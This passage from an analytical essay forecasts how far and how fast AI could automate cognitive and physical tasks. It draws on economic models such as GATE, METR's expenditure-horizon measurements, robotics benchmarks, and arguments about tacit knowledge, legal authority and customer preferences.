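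In his simulations, AI also speeds up AI research as it takes over more tasks. The median time from 20% to 100% automation is about three years, and 80% of the results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years. These results exclude simulations that do not reach full automation by 2100.

### GATE

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) turns the even spread into an explicit formula. The share of tasks that AI can automate stays at a starting value *f*<sub>0</sub> until effective compute *C* reaches a threshold. It then rises as

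*f* = *f*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>) × (log<sub>10</sub> *C* − log<sub>10</sub> *T* + Δ) / Δ

until *C* reaches *T*, where the share is 100%. Δ is the number of tenfold increases between the threshold and *T*. With Davidson's figures (*f*<sub>0</sub> = 20%, *T* = 10<sup>36</sup> and Δ = 4), the formula gives 60% at 10<sup>34</sup> operations and reproduces the even-spread column above.

*T* and Δ are guesses, and Δ is essentially the same as Davidson's gap. The starting share *f*<sub>0</sub> is based on some data, though not on a count of tasks. Epoch AI chose the value that makes spending on computing in the model match such spending's actual share of the world economy.

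Low spending is weak evidence that machines do few tasks. Tom Cunningham's *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can be very valuable even if firms spend little on them, because agents do many things cheaply and extra spending then adds little. If spending 1% more on agents raises the value of their work by only 0.1%, a firm that spends the most profitable amount gets ten dollars of value for each dollar it spends. GATE accounts for some of this effect by modeling how tasks depend on one another, but *f*<sub>0</sub> is then only as accurate as the assumptions about that dependence.

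Users of GATE can replace the formula with any other, including one with a long tail. Epoch AI acknowledges that real tasks differ in more than one way, and that the model leaves out new tasks.

### When each domain has its own frontier

Placing all tasks on a single line implies that a gain in capability helps with every task. If gains in one domain carry over only weakly to others, machines can do a task only once they are capable enough in every domain it involves. Translating our French supply contract takes good English, knowledge of two legal systems and an understanding of what the client wants, so superhuman English would not make up for ignorance of French law.

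Suppose that half of the remaining 80 points are in domains, such as programming, that get the full benefit of each tenfold increase, and the other half are in domains that advance only a third as far. After four increases, machines have finished the first half but automated a third of the second, so about 27% of all tasks remain. Finishing them takes another eight increases. The pace falls from 13 points per increase to three, as it might with a long tail, even though every domain has an upper limit. Developers could shorten the wait by training in the slow domains directly.

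In a separate post about his report, Davidson gives AI's uneven abilities as the main reason to expect a slow crossing. AI might have such strong advantages at some tasks that it automates 20% of all tasks long before it can do the rest. He notes that most of the evidence for a small gap, including the brain comparison, does not account for this unevenness because it places intelligence on a single scale, as his own model does. Without the brain comparison, his numerical estimates of the gap start at about five tenfold increases, but the difficulty of automating only part of a job still points to a smaller gap.

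### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose that an attempt by a machine costs *a*, that checking it costs *k*, and that the result is acceptable with probability *p*. If failures are independent and the check catches them all, the cost per accepted result is

(*a* + *k*) / *p*

and the machine is worth using if this is less than a person would charge. For a $1,600 task, a machine with *a* = $50, *k* = $200 and *p* = 50% costs $500 per accepted result. At *p* = 10% it costs $2,500, and the person is cheaper. Making the machine free would only bring that down to $2,000, because most of the cost is checking.

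As *p* approaches zero, the cost rises without limit, so the capability frontier is the point beyond which no amount of spending is enough. Similarly, METR (2026) describes measuring an agent by how much it must spend to reach a given score. This amount is finite only if the agent can reach that score.

In GATE, machines can also do some tasks just past the frontier. A model with too little training for a task can still do it, up to a limit, by using more computation each time it runs. In the simplest version, a model with a tenth of the training a task requires needs ten times as much computation per result.

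From his reading of the evidence, Cunningham thinks agents generally either do a task for less than a person would charge or cannot do it at all. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's data and found support for this. When spending on each task is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, time horizons grow almost as fast as without the cap.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that agents could become less competitive even as their time horizons rise, if the cost of running them grows faster than the length of task they can complete. Redwood Research found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each new model's 50% horizon had not increased. But it counted the cost of the average successful attempt, not of failures or checking. At a 50% success rate, a machine that costs 1/32 as much as a human per attempt costs 1/16 as much per success, which is still very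 cheap unless checking takes a lot of someone's time.

The share of work that machines do also depends on how much machine capacity there is. In Korinek and Suh's model, one unit of machine capacity does as much as one unit of labour on any task that machines can do. If there is ten times as much machine capacity as human labour, people still do one eleventh of the work even when machines can do every task, because machine capacity is limited.

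### METR's expenditure horizon

Some work is measured by how much improvement a given budget buys. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed in July a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. METR concluded that a 1% speed-up takes roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

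Six AI models then started from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each to spend on running the model and its experiments. After METR re-tested their results, these were the findings for the two strongest:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up achieved | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Part of it that the contest's maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
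| Horizon if people need only $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a speed-up of about 4%. The agents were cheaper only for about the first 1%, most of which came from adjusting settings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held when re-tested. The horizons would also have been shorter if METR had counted only work the maintainer would accept, a standard closer to automation as defined here.

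The results in the table also depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR calls highly uncertain and has probably underestimated. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of them. It does not expect a more efficient setup to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents ran out of good ideas before they had spent their budgets. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, newer models that might do considerably better.

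In a related contest, agents have beaten the human record, but they may have cost more than people would for the same progress. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to as few as 2,930, or 2%. They used about 14,000 hours of processor time over some 10,000 runs, which would cost $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. At METR's rate for the main contest, 2% of human progress would cost $5,000. The comparison is loose because the contests differ, and the company says it used processors that were otherwise idle.

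An agent that was cheaper than people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that AI research would count as automated by many definitions if this were true throughout the field.

### Work that people never did

All these models start from tasks that people do, but machines more capable than people can also do work that nobody does, either because nobody could do it or because nobody would have paid for it.

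Without a computer, no person can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence to a useful standard. Biologists measure the shape in a laboratory, which can take months or years for one protein. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence, and in 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, though their reliability varies. Measurement and prediction can give the same result, but they are different tasks with different inputs, and only measurement was ever part of a person's job.

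The online retailer JD uses AI for work that was probably never worth paying people to do. *Import AI 464*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes the system, which maintains a catalogue of tens of billions of products and processes hundreds of millions of item updates a day. If a person needed 30 seconds for each update, 300 million would take 2.5 million hours, a full day's work for over 300,000 people. JD would surely not have hired that many, although merchants and simpler software must have done some of this work before.

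The amount of work that is worth doing only because machines can do it cheaply could grow quickly, even if machines never think better than people. When the price of reading a document falls from $50 to five cents, a firm may start reading every document it holds.

### A percentage of which tasks?

New tasks make it hard to say what share of "all tasks" machines can do. Suppose people do 100 kinds of task and machines can do 60 of them. If machines take on another 100 kinds that nobody did before, they can do 160 out of 200, or 80%, although no person's work has changed. If people instead invent 50 new kinds that machines cannot yet do, the share falls to 40% without the machines getting any worse. Clark expects people to find new tasks too, but is betting that machines' abilities will grow faster.

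Acemoglu and Restrepo keep the total number of tasks constant by dropping an old task for each new one. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine the same small tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, describing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. Their argument is plausible for jobs that people invent for themselves, because those jobs can only draw on abilities that people have. It is harder to apply to AlphaFold, which does a task that nobody could do.

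Davidson weights tasks by their value in 2020, although he acknowledges that the list of tasks is not fixed. His 100% therefore means all the cognitive work people were paid for in 2020, and a task nobody paid for then has no weight. The choice of weights can matter as much as the list. JD's catalogue updates would outweigh almost any human occupation if tasks were weighted by number of results, but they might hardly count if weighted by what anyone would pay for each update.

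## Which tasks would greater cognitive capacity alone not automate?

Some tasks require physical dexterity, time for something to grow, or legal authorization as well as cognitive capacity. In models of the task frontier, however, a capable enough machine can do any task. The sixth step of the forecasting argument is that these other requirements keep few tasks out of reach. This depends on how often a machine with superhuman cognition could get around them, perhaps by designing a better robot or persuading a regulator to change a rule.

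### Robots in late 2026

In a 2025 contest, software controlled robots in simulated homes. The best team fully completed 12.4% of the chores and scored about 26% with partial credit, according to the full chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Technical Performance*, a summary page from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presents this result as a 12% success rate in real household tasks, and press reports have repeated that figure.

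In September 2026, the robot company Figure tested its humanoid in 30 real homes that it had never entered. The robot tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had trained for these chores elsewhere. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person intervening for safety. The results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review.

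The simulated contest used different and often longer chores, so the two results do not show a rise from 12% to 56%. Even 56% is low for a household. If the robot succeeds at each of the three chores that often, independently of the others, it finishes all three in only about 18% of homes.

Robots do much better in warehouses. The table gives some of the assessments by Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*.

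| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed |
| Folding clothes | Works in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a worker |
| Using a key | Severe limits in the laboratory | Five times slower than a person, no test on unfamiliar locks |
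| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | The robot positions planks and a person drives the screws |

A robot can partly make up for slowness by working longer hours, since 20 hours at a quarter of human speed equals five hours of human work. Unfamiliar surroundings are a bigger problem. A company can design a warehouse around its robots, but a building site changes every day. Precision matters too, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass.

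### Could better thinking make up for clumsy hands?

Robots lack data, among other things, and Stanford HAI calls this the biggest constraint. Ingenuity can help with the shortage. The company Figure first trained its model on recordings of people going about ordinary activities, and an otherwise identical model without this training succeeded only 9% of the time. Figure says its collection grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second.

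General-purpose language models are also getting better at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice runs, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 in November, compared with 46 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Scores include partial credit, and the newer model fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

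All nine models tested got full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. When they did get a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without using its fingers. They also depended on a separate controller to keep the robot balanced. Anthropic similarly says that today's leading models cannot control humanoids without a separate network already trained to move the body.

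Other tests show the same gap between planning and dexterity. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated benchmark RoboDojo because it did so well on tasks that require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that it struggled with precise movements. With real robot arms, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a trickier task in only 2 of 20, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

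Better software can remove some of these limits without a better robot. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6 Astra or a later version used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with new controls built with OpenAI's coding agent. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Machines that write good software can therefore speed up robotics, though software cannot stop a robot's finger motors from overheating, as they did in a kitchen experiment that Berliner Zeitung describes.

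A superhuman engineer could design better motors, but factories would still have to make them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* puts worldwide industrial robot installations at just over 600,000 in 2025. The pace of installation limits how much physical work machines do more than it limits whether they can do it.

### Can advice replace practised hands?

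A machine that can't do manual work well could direct a person to do it. The best test of this idea is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

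Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models tended to get further through the tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Some failures came from wrong advice, which newer models might not give. Access to a 2025 model did not turn novices into competent technicians, but the trial leaves open how far perfect advice could take them.

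Even if perfect advice worked, the machine would automate the expert's thinking, not the physical task. The same is true when a remote operator takes over a home robot, a service the company 1X plans to offer for chores that its NEO robot cannot yet do.

### Waiting for the world

Some tasks take time no matter how well anyone thinks. A company that wants to know whether a drug prevents broken hips over five years has to observe patients for at least that long. Orchards also need years to bear fruit, and concrete needs time to harden.

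Better thinking can reduce the number of trials the company has to wait for. If it has ten candidate drugs, only one of which works, and tests them one after another in five-year trials, it needs 27.5 years on average to find the right one. A machine that picked the right drug first would need five years. A good early indicator, such as bone density, might shorten that trial, but somebody first has to establish that the indicator predicts fractures.

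Simulation could replace some experiments entirely, as AlphaFold's predictions have replaced some protein measurements. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and a simulation can leave out something that nobody thought to include. Understanding Robots describes one company's robot that walked well on almost every surface until it reached an unusually rough carpet, and another company's warehouse simulation that wrongly assumed workers would always go to the nearest robot. A more intelligent designer would foresee more of these problems, but would still need a real-world test to know that none remained.

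The need to wait does little to prevent automation, because a machine can wait as well as a person can. If a machine designs a drug trial, monitors it and analyses the results, it has automated that work even though the trial still takes five years. The delay does limit how much faster than people a machine can finish the work, and how quickly it can learn from the results.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

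A translator working on a contract may know that a French manufacturer's director uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense, because the director once explained it over lunch. A machine cannot reliably work this out from the contract, but it can ask the director.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, calls this kind of familiarity "operational metis", after a Greek word for practical knowledge. One example is a harbour pilot's knowledge of the local channels. Li accepts that machines can gradually acquire it and that people can reduce the need for it, for example by dredging a channel so that ships need less local guidance.

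Asking people for information does not work when they have a reason to withhold it. A supplier will not reveal the lowest price it would accept, though a clever negotiator may infer something from its behaviour. Companies may also refuse to let a machine listen to their meetings. In that case, more intelligence would help only a little, much less than permission would.

### The "Metis AI" argument

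Li's main claim is that machines still cannot take over some work that people do entirely on computers. Such work depends on "constitutive metis", knowledge that arises only in dealings between people. Li argues that writing this knowledge down destroys it. For example, a doctor planning cancer treatment learns what a patient means by "quality of life" through a conversation that may also change the patient's mind.

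Li identifies five properties that make digital work resistant to automation:

- Nobody can undo the consequences.
- The main difficulty is managing relationships, such as building trust.
- The rules are vague or people disagree about what they mean.
- Opponents adapt to whatever the machine does.
- A particular person has to answer for the result.

Li considers the resistance permanent because these are properties of human institutions, not of current AI systems. But two of the five properties do not clearly favour people. Opponents adapt to human decisions too, and machines already beat people at poker and Go, where the task is to adapt to an opponent. Li's examples also conflict on this point. Li first presents spam filtering as a task that AI handles well, but later describes a hobby forum full of AI-generated spam where spammers defeat every detector.

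Li also argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early when a decision is irreversible. This is a fair criticism of a badly designed system, but a machine can calculate the value of waiting for more information, using methods developed by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whom Li cites. Irreversible decisions require more reliability, which is a matter of capability.

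Several of Li's cases contain both a part that better machines could do and a part that they could not settle alone:

| Case | What more capability could provide | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cancer treatment | Better predictions, and a plan that fits the patient's other illnesses | The patient's consent and a doctor's legal responsibility |
| Dividing medical supplies among three refugee camps | Better forecasts, and detection of inflated case numbers | How to weigh lives saved against fairness to a persecuted minority |
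| Applying a new law against "unjustified disparate impact" in lending | Calculations of every proposed measure of fairness, and a forecast of how courts will rule | An authoritative ruling and an officer's certification |
| Filing a routine tax return | Everything except the signature | The signature |

Li's strongest-looking evidence, IBM's Watson for Oncology, belongs in the middle column. Oncologists rejected up to half of its recommendations, which Li attributes to the fact that it did not consider patients' other illnesses, local drug supplies and insurance. A better system could take all of these into account. The refugee camps are a harder case, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about what is fair. A machine could propose a compromise, but the groups involved would have to accept it.

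### Authority and liability

When the law reserves a decision for a person, a machine cannot take it over just by deciding better. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. It still required them to exercise independent judgement in sentencing, so even a perfect estimate would not give the computer the authority to pass sentence.

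Liability is easier to deal with, because a company can accept it for a machine's errors. In the earlier example, uncorrected errors cost an expected $500 per contract. If they became a hundred times rarer, the expected cost would fall to $5, which an insurer could cover cheaply. But if the English court required a named person to certify the translation, insurance would not meet that requirement.

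Good performance can persuade institutions to change their rules. Waymo's paid driverless taxi trips in California rose from almost none a week in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Waymo reports eight injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 198 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The state regulator had not approved Tesla to offer such a service, so permission depended on the company as well as the task.

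A superhuman machine might also argue for changing the law, and the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest it could argue well. Legislators could still refuse, perhaps because they want someone they can question or punish when things go wrong. Formal rules may also protect less human work than they appear to. Li cites research showing that people tend to accept a machine's recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong, so a judge or doctor might keep the authority while the machine in effect makes the decision.

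### When the customer wants a person

People still follow chess matches between human players, even though a phone can play better than either of them. They want to see what a person can do, so no improvement in a chess program would let it replace the players. A patient may also want comfort from someone who has been afraid of dying. A machine that pretended to be human might satisfy the patient for a while, but only by deceiving them about having felt that fear.

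Such preferences may be less common than people think. Someone who says they want a human companion may really want patience and attention, which a machine could provide. A 2025 review of 41 studies of robots that support older people, cited by Market Business News, found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. If customers prefer people only because machines are currently worse, they will change their minds as machines improve.

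### Which barriers would fall?

Greater capability should keep reducing the barriers posed by poor robot control, bad advice, adaptive opponents and irreversible mistakes. It can also lower the number of experiments people have to wait for and recover some knowledge that nobody wrote down. Progress will probably be slower in physical work than in software, because someone has to build and test the machines.

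Only people's choices or the law can remove some barriers to automation. People are entitled to keep some secrets, some decisions need an authorised person, people dispute what is fair, and customers want some services from a human being. Better machines may give people reasons to remove these barriers, but legislatures and customers can also create new ones as machines improve.
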